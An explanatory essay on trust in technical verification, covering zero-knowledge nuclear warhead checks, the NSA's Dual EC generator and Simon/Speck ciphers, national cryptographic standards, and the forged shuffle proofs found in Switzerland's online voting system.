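Philippe, Glaser and others explain the idea as a game in INMM's *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (2014), the proceedings of a workshop for nuclear inspectors and engineers. Alice has two cups and wants to show Bob that they hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. If each holds 37, she secretly puts 63 marbles in each of two buckets. Bob decides which cup to pour into which bucket and counts 100 marbles in each. He knew beforehand that he would count 100 if Alice was honest, so he learns nothing about how many marbles the cups held.

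If the second cup holds only 30, Alice could prepare one bucket with 63 and the other with 70. But Bob has an even chance of pairing each bucket with the wrong cup, and then he will count 107 and 93.

Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston of Princeton and Boaz Barak, then at Microsoft Research, replaced the marbles with neutrons. They set out the steps of their protocol in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier* (2013) and published it in *Nature* the next year as *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*. The protocol uses "bubble detectors", glass tubes of gel full of microscopic superheated droplets. A fast neutron that hits a droplet can make it expand into a visible bubble, which stays in the gel. Bubbles therefore add up over time, and nobody can tell an old one from a new one.

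1. The two sides take a reference warhead, chosen at random, from a site where the host has weapons deployed. They seal it in a container and bring it to the dismantling site along with the warhead to be tested.
2. They agree on a bubble count, say 1,000, which is what a detector would register if nothing stood in the beam.
3. The inspector announces the angles and detector positions that she wants.
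4. The host, which knows how many neutrons a genuine warhead lets through to each position, secretly exposes a pair of detectors in advance to make up the difference.
5. The inspector chooses which detector of each pair goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the test object.
6. A beam of neutrons passes through both objects, and the two sides count the bubbles.

Suppose a genuine warhead lets through enough neutrons to make 600 bubbles at some position. The host preloads both detectors with 400 bubbles there, so a genuine warhead brings either one to about 1,000. A fake that lets through enough neutrons to make 700 would bring its detector to about 1,100. The host could hide the difference by preloading the fake's detector with only 300, but if the inspector puts that detector behind the reference warhead instead, the counts will be about 900 and 1,100.

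Neutron counts also vary at random, and this variation could itself reveal something about the weapon. The variance of such a count equals its average, and the sum of two counts behaves the same way. A preload averaging 400 plus a measurement averaging 600 therefore varies exactly like a single count averaging 1,000, typically by about 32 either way. As long as the host builds the right randomness into its preloads, the inspector learns nothing about the weapon from either the total or its variation.

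One count of 1,100 would be suspicious, and dozens would be strong evidence of a fake. Glaser and colleagues simulated a British calibration object containing 7.75 kilograms of tungsten, and then replaced the tungsten with lead. They set the pass mark so that 5 per cent of genuine objects would fail. With 60 to 65 detectors, the fake passed less than 1 per cent of the time.

### The odds, and what a false alarm costs

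With one reference and one test object, a cheating host has a 1/2 chance of escaping detection in each round if the measurement always catches a mismatch. Its chance of escaping detection through five rounds is 1 in 32, or about 3 per cent. Testing many objects together is quicker. In *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Philippe, Barak and Glaser consider a host that presents a reference and 25 supposed warheads, one of which is fake, and makes one preload to match the fake. The inspector assigns the 26 preloads at random, so the fake has a 1 in 26 chance of getting its matching preload, and the host has a 96 per cent chance of being exposed.

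Real measurements sometimes miss a mismatch. Let *n* be the number of objects including the reference, and β the chance that a mismatched object passes anyway. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, show that the host's chance of escaping is at most

1/n + β(1 − 1/n).

With ten objects and β at 10 per cent, the limit is 0.19. They suggest that 19 per cent "may be sufficient to deter". The limit is the same whether the host substitutes one fake or replaces all nine of the warheads under inspection, because in both cases a single odd preload must happen to be paired with a single odd object. A state willing to take that risk might as well replace all nine.

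Nine independent rounds would bring the figure below one in a million, but they would require ninety measurements. If 5 per cent of honest objects fail, four or five of those measurements will be false alarms. Glaser and colleagues would retest the objects that failed, which is routine for a physicist, but a head of government may find it harder to announce that several warheads failed and that this was expected.

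### Experiments with metal cubes

Philippe and colleagues tested the measurement at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. In place of a warhead, they used a pattern of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes under an aluminium hood, with seven bubble detectors in a row behind it. They preloaded the detectors for the reference pattern, then exposed them behind an identical pattern and behind four altered ones. Each test combined ten exposures, with a target of 1,191 bubbles per detector.

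| Pattern behind the hood | Chance that a matching pattern would deviate this much |
|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 47% |
| Swapped left to right | Less than 1 in 10 million billion |
| One steel cube added | Less than 1 in 10 million billion |
| One steel cube removed | About 3 in 10 million billion |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 1.3% |

The matching pattern gave a flat result, with about as much scatter as the team had predicted. Three of the four fakes stood out clearly. The fourth fails at a 5 per cent threshold but passes at 1 per cent, so whether it counts as a fake depends on the threshold the two states have agreed on. Philippe and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend a tighter criterion or more testing for such results. In a dispute, a government that disliked the outcome could attack the threshold without understanding the physics.

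The cubes contained no uranium or plutonium, and the team tested them at one angle and one neutron energy. Neutrons of this energy hardly distinguish uranium-235, which a bomb needs, from the more common uranium-238. The designers would add detectors to the side of the object or use slower neutrons to tell the two kinds of uranium apart.

Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues (2016) addressed this weakness in *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads*. Their method would establish an object's shape and isotopes (the variants of each element), and would scramble the measurement physically, without electronics or software, before the inspector sees it. Kemp announced it on Twitter as "the first unspoofable warhead verification system". "Unspoofable" was premature, because he and his colleagues had said only that their mechanism "could" reject fakes.

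Two later studies from the same department at MIT developed related ideas. Hecla and Danagoulian (2018), in *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena*, simulated a check that depends on how particular isotopes absorb neutrons, and found that it caught fakes and revealed nothing. Engel and Danagoulian (2019), in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, tried a version in the laboratory. The host would place a secret filter in the beam, so that the inspector sees only the combined thickness of filter and warhead. But the paper's supplement explains that the experiments tested only whether the method detects fakes, not the encryption. A host would want the encryption tested before exposing its warheads to the machine.

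### What the Sandia panel found

On 3 September 2014, Sandia National Laboratories gathered specialists in cryptography, arms control and radiation detection in Albuquerque to examine the Princeton protocol. *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015) gives the panel's conclusions, and the review by the team that supplied the example of Alice's square roots develops them. The panel liked a good deal of the protocol. The inspector's last-minute choice gives her some control over the measurement, while in most schemes the host runs all of it and she only watches. She could also make the same kind of choice with almost any detector. But the panel found that the comparison with cryptography "breaks down quickly".

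The panel's most damaging objection is that the protocol shows only that objects are alike, so a set of identical empty containers would pass. To learn that they are warheads, the inspector needs one object that she already believes is a warhead, and the panel "saw no way around this requirement". Hecla and Danagoulian's method likewise compares each weapon with a previously authenticated one. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the reference object is a dummy, running more rounds of the test does not reduce that chance.

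Taking the reference from a deployed missile is a decent answer, since a state that put dummy warheads on its missiles to fool inspectors would be disarming itself. But the reference then has to be present at every later inspection, and the inspector has to rely on years of seals, guards and records to believe that nobody has swapped it. In presentation slides, Marleau and colleagues also raise the possibility of dismantling a randomly chosen warhead to confirm that its explosives would go off, which would bring back much of the secrecy problem. A leader needs no mathematics to ask her advisers where the reference came from and who has had access to it.

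Another objection was the time required. A computer can repeat Alice and Bob's exchange in seconds, but Marleau and colleagues expected each warhead measurement to take from tens of minutes to hours, and thought it unrealistic to make many more than tens of measurements per object. The panel doubted that either side would tolerate even one false alarm with so few tests.

Failed tests also reveal secrets. The preload is in effect a photographic negative of the warhead, and anything that spoils the match exposes part of that negative. If the beam failed to switch on, the inspector would see the whole negative. If the host placed the container a few millimetres off, edges would appear in the image. Even errors too slight to fail a test could add up to a usable picture over many inspections. Glaser and colleagues had already suggested shuffling the detectors before anyone reads their counts,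 so that the inspector sees how many counts are off but not where. The panel proposed the same remedy, though it wasn't sure that revealing only the spread of the counts would be harmless.

The designers see this leak as partly an advantage. Interviewed by Davinroy in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Glaser argues that a cheat who fails will have "revealed the secret to the inspector", which should discourage cheating. The risk of a leak would also frighten an honest host. If its technicians suspected that a container had slipped, they would want to stop before anyone looked at the detectors, and the other side would see a state refusing to show its results.

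An inspector would want to see the test reject something before she trusted it. But if she puts a known fake in front of detectors loaded for a real warhead, the result reveals the design. She can try the equipment on harmless objects, as the Princeton team did with its cubes, but she may never see it reject a fake in an actual warhead inspection.

As the panel noted, both states will also want to convince third parties, but the warhead check, like Bob's transcript, can't convince anyone who wasn't there. The agreed count is the count with no object in the beam, so a tube that has passed looks exactly like one exposed to an empty room. Outsiders have to send observers or trust those present. A successful inspection would therefore end much as an ordinary one does, with an official signing a statement about what she saw.

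### Whose machine is it?

In the interview with Davinroy, Glaser also says that information barriers have been held up for decades because the owner of a warhead will accept only electronics it has supplied itself. The owner fears that an inspector's device would secretly record the design. It also keeps the electronics after the test, because they have handled classified data. The inspector therefore has to rely on a green light from a machine that belongs to the party she suspects.

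The workshop paper in INMM's proceedings lists ways a host could exploit this. The host could alter a chip during design, manufacture or transit. The alteration might stay dormant until the chip reached a certain temperature, so an inspector testing a sample at home would see nothing wrong. Researchers had recently shown that a manufacturer could change the chemical treatment of the silicon in a way that no available inspection method would detect. Cryptography doesn't protect against any of this, because an altered device can still put a valid signature on a false result.

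Bubble detectors are the most direct answer. They have no circuits, and after an honest test they contain no secret information, so the inspector can take them away. The protocol also lets her have some of them pressurized until the bubbles vanish, then expose them again to confirm that they respond properly. The neutron source still needs electronics, but it contains no secret information either, and each side monitors the beam with its own instrument. In practice, the Princeton team also relied on a commercial camera system and software to count the bubbles, then checked the results by eye on large prints.

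This reply is useful to a leader as well as her experts, because she can understand that every tube should contain about a thousand bubbles and, given enough time, could count them herself. She would still need someone to tell her how the tubes got into the room.

Philippe and colleagues suggest reversing the custody arrangement. The inspector supplies a box that can output only pass or fail. The host runs the test, commits to the answer without revealing it, and then keeps the box and may take it apart. The host releases the answer only once satisfied that the box contains no spying equipment. The inspector has the assurance of having built the machine, but she must worry about what the host did with it during the test. Goldston prefers that the two sides jointly develop a simple device, so that both understand it when it arrives. Britain and Norway have developed an information barrier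 together, but they already had friendly relations. The INMM paper expresses doubt that such a device would convince "truly skeptical" parties, and a host could still work in secret on ways to defeat the shared design.

Glaser's other answer is to use very old computers. *Hardware Security at the Limit* (Glaser, 2018) describes a detector built around the 6502, a 1970s processor used in early home computers such as the Apple II, with punched cards to store the sensitive data. Nobody designing that chip could have planned to cheat in a warhead inspection forty years later. It is also simple enough for specialists to examine far more thoroughly than a modern processor. I doubt many ministers could judge the circuit, but most could follow the argument and repeat it in a television interview. However, a host might manufacture a new chip that looks like an old one, and only specialists could tell.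 Philippe and d'Errico (2020), in *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*, look for protection in the sensor material itself, which they designed to produce trustworthy data without any electronics. This helps the experts, but a leader would have to hear about it from them.

### A passport with two hash functions

Perry and Daniil Zhukov propose tracking a warhead through its records, without removing it from its bunker for inspection. In their "warhead passport", each state keeps a secret log of where a weapon is and what is done to it. Whenever the weapon is moved or repaired, the state sends its rival a commitment to the new entry and a short proof that the change obeys the treaty's rules. Each entry includes the commitment to the previous one, so nobody can change earlier entries unnoticed. At agreed intervals, the rival picks some commitments and asks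 to see particular details, such as the weapon's location.

The commitments need a hash function, and neither state trusts one that the other has chosen, for fear of a hidden weakness. Perry and Zhukov therefore use both countries' standards, one after the other:

H(x) = SHA-256(x) followed by GOST R 34.11-94(x).

A cheat who wanted to substitute a false entry for a real one would have to find two entries that give the same result under both the American function and the Russian one, so the records are safe from tampering as long as either function remains secure. But these functions need far more computation than one designed for such proofs. One step of a proof takes about 826,000 equations with SHA-256 alone, compared with 4,050 for a purpose-built function, and the Russian function adds more. A complete proof takes over half an hour to produce, though the other side can check it in about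 23 milliseconds.

That is a large burden for a mostly political benefit, but it may well be worth accepting. A leader can't assess either hash function, but she can tell her legislature that the system uses the national standard and that the rival's standard cannot undermine the records by itself. Her experts should point out two limits to this reassurance. The combined value contains both hashes in full, so a flaw that let someone recover data from either one would expose the secrets, even if the other were sound. Both states also depend on the same proof system, Groth16, and the same trusted setup, with no separate Russian and American versions of either.

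The proofs cannot detect a warhead that was never entered in the log. Perry and Zhukov argue that states have strong reasons to keep their own inventories accurate, because false records could lead to lost weapons and foreign intelligence might spot the discrepancies. This argument is plausible for warheads in the regular system but weaker for a small reserve that a government has decided to hide. Perry and Zhukov expect on-site inspections to continue.

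They illustrate one difficulty with a Russian train carrying a warhead across Siberia. The treaty allows 72 to 80 hours for the journey, but a blizzard delays the train by a day, and Russia can no longer prove that it followed the rules. Instead, it sends a proof that it is declaring an exception, with an explanation. If the United States doesn't believe the explanation, the matter goes to a joint commission. The cryptography establishes exactly when Russia broke the rule and what excuse it gave, but diplomats have to settle whether the excuse is acceptable.

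No treaty is known to have used any of these methods. The agreements from the 1970s to New START relied on satellites, notifications and inspections of missiles and bombers. Glaser wrote in 2018 that almost thirty years of research had produced no widely accepted system for checking warheads. *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads*, published in 2023, describes the best protocol as not fully worked out. The passport got as far as a demonstration to the US State Department, also in 2023. Goldston told Davinroy in 2015 that the work was a matter of "Wait and Hurry Up", meaning that researchers have enough money to play with the idea until politicians suddenly ask what they have got.

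## Encryption standards designed by the US National Security Agency

The designers of the warhead passport used both an American and a Russian hash function because neither state would rely on the other's alone. Other governments similarly have to decide whether to rely on cryptography from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications and also intercepts and decodes foreign ones.

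Suspicion of NSA has sometimes been misplaced. In the 1970s the agency suggested changes to part of the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher for civilian use. Nobody explained the changes, and outsiders suspected a hidden weakness. Years later, academic cryptographers found that the changes protected the cipher against an attack they had not known about. But NSA also argued for a shorter key, which did weaken the cipher. *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a report by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, describes both episodes. It was published during a review prompted by a later NSA design, a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC.

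### Two points and a hidden number

Computers need random numbers to make secret keys. Genuine randomness is scarce, so software stretches a small amount of it into a long stream of numbers. Anyone who can predict the stream can usually work out the keys, even if the cipher is strong.

Dual EC produces its stream with two fixed public points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. At each step the generator holds a secret number, s, and does two things:

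1. It adds together s copies of Q and outputs the horizontal coordinate of the result, leaving off the first 16 bits.
2. It adds together s copies of P and keeps the horizontal coordinate as its next secret number.

Now suppose that somebody knows a number d such that P equals d copies of Q. From one output she can recover the point sQ, after trying at most 65,536 values for the missing bits. She then adds together d copies of that point:

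d × (sQ) = s × (dQ) = sP.

The coordinate of sP is the generator's next secret number, so she can predict everything that follows.

The same trick works with remainders after division by 101. Let Q be 7 and d be 5, so that P is 35. If s is 12, the output is 12 × 7 = 84, and the next secret is 16, the remainder of 12 × 35 = 420. Someone who sees the 84 and knows d can multiply 84 by 5 and also get 16. Anyone could find d by dividing when the numbers are this small, but finding it on a large elliptic curve is the same kind of hard problem that protects Bitcoin keys.

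Shumow and Ferguson pointed out in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90* that such a number must exist for any P and Q on these curves. It matters only if somebody knows it. A designer who picks d first and calculates one point from the other will know it. Designers can avoid knowing it by hashing a public phrase to derive Q, and they can then show everyone the phrase.

Nobody has published the real d. In *Dual EC*, Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) describe how they and others therefore put their own points into several programs that secure web connections, then attacked those programs. Using a small research cluster, they broke a connection in under three seconds with one version of a library from RSA Security, and in about three hours in the hardest case they tried against Microsoft's.

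### Who knew, and when

In October 2004 John Kelsey of NIST asked Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a workshop that summer, where Q came from. Johnson replied that it was in essence "the public key for some random private key". That private key is the number that opens the back door. He added that the designers could have generated Q openly, but that the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and he could not discuss it in public. Ten years later, Kelsey said he had not seen at the time why this mattered.

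By January 2005 two cryptographers at the Canadian company Certicom had noticed the back door and filed a patent application that described it and ways to avoid it. They apparently did not tell the American standards committee that was drafting the generator. The US patent office sent the application to the Defense Department for a secrecy review that spring, so Bernstein and colleagues conclude that NSA knew of the back door by April 2005. The application appeared online in July 2006 but went almost unnoticed until December 2013.

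Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reported the problem to the committee in 2005. According to Kelsey, NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and wanted to keep them because existing devices used them. NIST added an appendix on generating other points but recommended against doing so, and its testing programme refused to certify products that used them.

In 2003, the United States objected to the whole of a draft standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and supplied a 153-page replacement containing Dual EC. Ashur and Luykx note in *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of Simon and Speck* that ISO adopted Dual EC in November 2005, although it is usually dated to June 2006, when NIST published it in Special Publication 800-90.

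Shumow and Ferguson gave their public warning in a short talk at a cryptography conference in August 2007. That November, the security writer Bruce Schneier brought it to a wider audience in a *Wired* article, *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?*, and advised readers never to use the generator. NIST replied to him that it had no evidence anybody held the secret number, and that it was keeping the algorithm.

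### Why a correct warning was not enough

Nobody disputed the algebra, which a competent student could check in an afternoon. But it showed only that the designer could have kept a key, and NIST wanted evidence that the designer had kept one. A NIST staff member later told the reviewers that NIST had asked itself "Do we think there is a trapdoor?" when it should have asked whether a standard ought to include an algorithm that could have one.

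NIST was also poorly placed to challenge NSA. Edward Felten of Princeton, one of the reviewers, found that NIST had nobody on staff with expertise in elliptic curves at the time and deferred to NSA, which had a great deal of that expertise. In an internal draft Kelsey wrote "I'm really blowing smoke here" and asked for help from someone who understood the attacks. The law required NIST to consult NSA, the Defense Department was already using the generator, and NIST's staff thought a back door unlikely.

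In early 2006 academics showed that Dual EC's output was measurably biased, a basic fault in a random-number generator. The obvious repair, discarding more bits of each output, would also have made the back door impractical. NSA said the repair was unnecessary, and NIST agreed. In March 2007 NIST published a different change, an extra step that it said would protect past outputs if someone stole the generator's secret. Bernstein and colleagues show that the extra step also made the back door work in many cases where the 2006 version had blocked it, and that a simpler change would have given better protection.

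Richard George, a former technical director at NSA, gave a more innocent account in 2014. He said that NSA wanted the generator for its own use, and that he had told the standards writers nobody else would choose anything so slow and ugly. But RSA Security had made it the default in a widely used library, and Reuters reported in December 2013 that NSA had paid the company $10 million under the deal. George also challenged critics to generate their own points and show that the attack worked in real life, an experiment Bernstein and his co-workers had posted a month earlier.

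### What changed NIST's mind

On 5 September 2013 three news organisations reported on classified documents, leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that described a programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption and influence standards. Within days NIST advised people to stop using Dual EC. On 21 April 2014 it issued a draft standard without Dual EC, and in 2015 it made the removal final. NIST (2014) based the removal on its own evaluation and "the lack of public confidence in the algorithm".

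The mathematics had been public for six years when front-page stories provided evidence of NSA's intentions in the agency's own words. Reviewers still disagreed about what NSA had done. Felten thought it "highly likely" that NSA had created a back door, while Steven Lipner of Microsoft saw no clear sign of a deliberate attempt to weaken the algorithm and considered the Snowden allegations unconfirmed. A head of government who asked both men for advice would have heard different views of NSA's guilt but the same recommendation, because neither thought a standard should contain constants nobody could account for.

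Felten suggested that NIST could have held a public ceremony to choose new points by a procedure already printed in the standard's appendix. The ceremony would have provided modest cryptographic evidence, and officials could have watched it. The review also urged NIST to hire more cryptographers, to be ready to reject NSA's advice and to use open competitions where it could. NIST finalised its revised procedures in March 2016.

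### Simon and Speck

ISO delegates remembered Dual EC when the NSA made its next proposal, Simon and Speck. The agency had published these two families of ciphers in 2013 for cheap devices with little computing power. Only four of the national standards bodies that make up ISO responded to the first consultation. The United States and Russia supported the ciphers, while Germany and Norway objected.

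Nobody can prove that a practical cipher of this kind is secure. Instead, designers usually publish the attacks they tried and explain why these failed, and other people then look for better ones. Such a cipher repeats a simple scrambling step for many rounds, and attackers begin with versions that have fewer rounds. The security margin is the share of rounds that the best attack has not reached.

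The NSA team first gave ISO an account of its own analysis in April 2017 and made the document public that June. It relied mainly on other people's published work and put the security margins at about 30 per cent on average and above 25 per cent in every case. Delegates combined figures from the same document and calculated margins of 12.5 to 27.8 per cent for nearly all versions of Simon, and no more than 18.2 per cent for any version of Speck. The designers replied that the delegates had mistaken a very cautious allowance for an exact value, and they halved the allowance in a revised edition. On either side's figures, no known attack got through all the rounds.

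Delegates also asked whether NSA had known in 2013 about all the attacks that academics later published, and whether it knew of any others. The designers, who were also the project's editors, refused to answer. An academic team could have answered both questions easily, but a truthful answer from an intelligence agency might reveal what it can break.

In *Distrustful U.S. allies force spy agency to back down in encryption fight*, Menn (2017) reports that experts from countries including Germany, Japan and Israel feared that the NSA was promoting the ciphers because it knew how to break them. By then the agency had agreed to drop all but the strongest versions. When asked whether the agency could defeat the ciphers, NSA officials told Reuters, "We firmly believe they are secure."

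Under ISO's rules a two-thirds majority may count as consensus, though members are supposed to try to resolve every objection.

| Vote | To proceed | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| First national ballot, early 2017 | 15 | 8 | 65% |
| Second national ballot, later in 2017 | 15 | 7 | 68% |
| Third national ballot, early 2018 | 14 | 8 | 64% |
| Delegations meeting in Wuhan, April 2018 | 4 | 8 | 33% |

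Another 26 countries abstained in the first ballot, and many national bodies have no one able to judge a cipher. The project passed the threshold in the second ballot, but delegates at the meeting concluded from the unanswered questions that serious opposition remained, and they called a third ballot. In Wuhan the delegations voted to cancel the project, with four abstentions.

### The mathematics or the author?

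The delegates had a technical complaint that would have applied to any designer. ESMT's *The NSA still gets their way when it comes to cryptographic standards* points out that cryptographers consider it close to mandatory to publish a security analysis with a new cipher. Ashur and Luykx (2018), in *How we avoided a second Dual EC DRBG fiasco*, likewise put NSA's refusal to explain its choices first among their reasons for opposing the ciphers. Both men took part in the meetings and supplied much of the detailed public record of them, so that record leans towards the opponents' side.

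Yet Tomer Ashur, who represented Belgium, also wrote that "spying agencies have no place in civilian standardization", an objection that no security analysis could resolve. The working group stated that its decision was not a judgement on the security or quality of the ciphers, but that they had not gained the necessary confidence. In November 2018, seven months after the vote in Wuhan, ISO published standards for using both ciphers in radio-frequency tags, according to NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update*. A different subcommittee was responsible for these standards, and ISO/IEC confirmed the one for Simon in 2024.

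Delegates seem to have interpreted the gaps in the mathematics according to who had designed the ciphers. If a university team had left the same questions open, most people would have blamed careless writing. When NSA left them open, four years after the Snowden disclosures, it might have been hiding an attack. NSA's Neal Ziring replied that the agency had analysed both ciphers for several years and found them solid, but delegates could not inspect that work, and NSA had also vouched for Dual EC.

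### What an open competition gives an official

Governments can accept encryption designed by foreigners. In 1997 NIST invited proposals from around the world for a replacement for the Data Encryption Standard. Fifteen designs qualified, and in 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. It became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001, and the US government later approved it for top-secret information. Lipner calls this competition, and a later one for hash functions, examples of best practice.

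AES has no proof of security either, but the competition that selected it gave officials a history they could follow without the mathematics. Rival teams had strong reasons to attack each other's designs, and the losing finalists included a team with Schneier, Ferguson and Kelsey. NIST published its reasons for the choice. A minister applying tests like Goldman's, such as whether experts have answered their critics or have vested interests, could have found the evidence in public documents. Her own country's cryptographers could also have entered or attacked a design and told her what they found.

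NIST used a similar process to find encryption that a quantum computer could not break. It accepted 69 submissions from around the world in 2017 and published the first three standards, which were based largely on work by international teams, in August 2024. In 2022 two researchers in Belgium broke SIKE, a candidate that had survived several years of scrutiny, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. An official could take this as a sign that the examination was serious, or as a warning that another design might fail after adoption. Both conclusions are reasonable, and they are a good reason not to rely on a single algorithm.

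Openness has not ended the suspicion. Daniel Bernstein, who had entered his own designs, sued NIST in 2022 for records of its dealings with NSA over the competition. But he could ask for the reasons behind particular decisions, which is much harder when an agency says only that it generated something in a secure, classified way.

### Nvidia's chips and national algorithms

China has raised a similar suspicion about AI hardware. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip the American company had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, as well as claims that Nvidia already had the technology to track chips and shut them down remotely. It demanded an explanation and supporting documents, but published no evidence of a backdoor.

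Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches. Its chief security officer called the Clipper chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s for which government agencies held copies of the keys, a mistake that nobody should repeat. The denial may well be true, but Nvidia would have found it very hard to prove. A cryptographic proof can show that a chip carried out a particular calculation correctly, but a hidden function could stay dormant during that calculation. Beijing also wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much the regulator feared backdoors and how much it was bargaining.

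Several governments avoid the problem by writing their own algorithms. Russia and China require national ciphers in sensitive state systems. In February 2025, a Chinese standards institute invited proposals from around the world for a new generation of algorithms, including quantum-resistant ones, instead of adopting NIST's. A month earlier, South Korea had chosen four quantum-resistant designs from its own competition. The United States similarly requires its agencies to follow NIST's standards, whoever designed them, and the presidential order of June 2026 gives them deadlines for moving to quantum-resistant cryptography.

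A national algorithm protects a government from a foreign designer but does little to reassure anyone else. In 2019 the French researcher Léo Perrin showed that a table used in Russia's current cipher and hash function has a hidden structure, although the designers had described the table as random. No attack using this structure is known. The designers may have had an innocent reason for it, but a foreign government would have to take their word for that, as NIST took the NSA's.

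## Election proofs in Switzerland and the German ruling on voting machines

Governments can hire cryptographers to assess a cipher they doubt, but most voters can't, and an election has to satisfy voters, including those whose candidate lost. Switzerland and Germany have both had to decide how far a state may ask citizens to trust experts about the result. Switzerland was preparing to let specialists check online votes with cryptographic proofs when researchers forged some of these proofs in 2019. It went ahead in 2023 under stricter rules. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2009 that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election themselves.

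### What a proof of shuffling is for

Fifteen Swiss cantons ran more than 300 trials of online voting between 2004 and 2019. From 2016, four of them used a system from Swiss Post, the national postal service, with software by the Barcelona firm Scytl. Haines, Lewis and colleagues describe in *How not to prove your election outcome* how voters could check that their votes had arrived. Each voter received a sheet by post with a secret code for every possible answer. After she voted, the system sent back the codes for the answers it had recorded, and she compared them with her sheet. She needed no mathematics to do this, but she had to trust the office that printed the sheets.

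A voter could not learn from the codes what happened to her vote afterwards. Swiss rules also required any system serving a canton's whole electorate to include a way to check the count. Scytl and Swiss Post built a new version to meet this requirement. It worked roughly as follows.

1. Each voter's computer encrypts her vote. The encryption includes a random number, so two votes for the same candidate look different.
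2. A server takes the whole list, changes its order and adds fresh randomness to every vote, which alters how the vote looks but not what it contains.
3. Other servers do the same in turn.
4. The last server finishes the decryption, and the authorities count the votes.

If even one server's new order stays secret, nobody can tell who cast which vote. But every encrypted vote looks like random data, so a dishonest operator could insert other votes unnoticed. Each server must therefore produce a proof of shuffle, a zero-knowledge proof that the votes coming out are the same ones that went in, without revealing their new order. As Lewis, Pereira and Teague explain in *Ceci n'est pas une preuve* (2019), no group of insiders should be able to alter votes and still produce a proof that the verifier accepts, whether they hold the keys, wrote the software or run the servers.

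### A number nobody should know

To make its proof, a server first commits to the new order and then answers challenges about it. For a single number a, it picks a random r and publishes

C = Hʳ × Gᵃ,

where H and G are fixed numbers and the arithmetic uses only remainders after division by a very large prime. This fixes a only if nobody knows the exponent e for which G = Hᵉ. Anyone who does know it can swap a for another number, b, by replacing r with

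r + e(a − b),

and C stays the same.

In a small example that uses remainders after division by 23, H is 2 and e is 3, so G is 8. A server that commits to 5 with r = 4 publishes 3, the remainder of 2⁴ × 8⁵. Its operator can later claim that the number was 7 and r was 9, because 2⁹ × 8⁷ also leaves 3.

The NSA's Dual EC generator had the same kind of weakness, with two public constants and a hidden number that linked them. Scytl's program made each constant by raising a fixed number to a random power, so each server held the hidden numbers at least briefly. The proofs were sound only if the software then erased those numbers and nobody had copied them.

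The proof tests whether the committed list is a genuine reordering and whether it leads from the votes that went in to the votes that came out. Lewis and her co-authors worked out that an operator who knows those exponents can use an honest list for the first test and a different one for the second.

The forged proofs that Lewis, Pereira and Teague released cover four votes, with small prime numbers standing for the candidates. The votes went in as 2, 2, 3 and 7 and came out as 2, 3, 3 and 7, so candidate 3 won instead of candidate 2, and the verifier accepted the result. In the dishonest list, one outgoing vote for candidate 2 accounts for both original votes for that candidate. The altered vote has a weight of zero, so it does not affect the second test.

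To do this, an attacker needs the random numbers inside the votes he changes, which he could get by infecting voters' computers. Whoever runs the last server can carry out a second attack without those numbers, because he can finish the decryption and read the votes before shuffling them. He can add votes for a candidate only if the election's settings happen to allow it, but otherwise he can still spoil votes he dislikes. No change to the audit would have revealed afterwards whether anyone had done this. The flaw had to be fixed at the start, by deriving the constants through a public procedure that every verifier can repeat.

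Scytl already had a formal proof that its system was secure, and Lewis and colleagues saw no reason to think the proof contained an error. But the proof assumed that the shuffle was sound and did not model how the program chose the constants. Lewis and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had planted the flaw, but noted that a saboteur would do best to choose a flaw that looked like an accident.

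### Whom the Federal Chancellery believed

The Federal Chancellery, which authorises online voting, learned of the flaw because Swiss law required Swiss Post to publish the source code. The company did so on 7 February 2019 and then invited hackers to attack the system for four weeks. According to Swiss Post's *Ballot box not hacked, errors in the source code* (2019), about 3,200 people from 137 countries took part. They submitted 173 findings. The authorities and the company confirmed 16 of these, none of them critical. Readers of the source code had submitted 84 findings by then, and three were critical. A minister told only that thousands of hackers had failed to break in would have badly misjudged the system's security.

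Lewis and her co-authors never signed up for official access, which would have barred them from publishing a flaw until 45 days after their last exchange with the owners about it. They downloaded an unofficial copy instead, and researchers with official access confirmed that it was genuine. Lewis's team then contacted the Chancellery and Swiss Post, and all three agreed on when to publish the findings.

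On 12 March the Federal Chancellery accepted the finding in full. It announced in *Release of source code leads to discovery of flaw* (2019) that the system did not generate "conclusive mathematical proofs" and therefore failed to meet the legal requirements.

Others had examined the system before. Swiss Post's *Error in the source code discovered and rectified* calls the published code "certified", although Haines and colleagues describe the new version as still applying for certification for the full electorate. Swiss Post also admitted that the error had been found in 2017 and that Scytl had not fully corrected it. So at least one earlier check had found the error, but nobody had made sure that the repair was complete.

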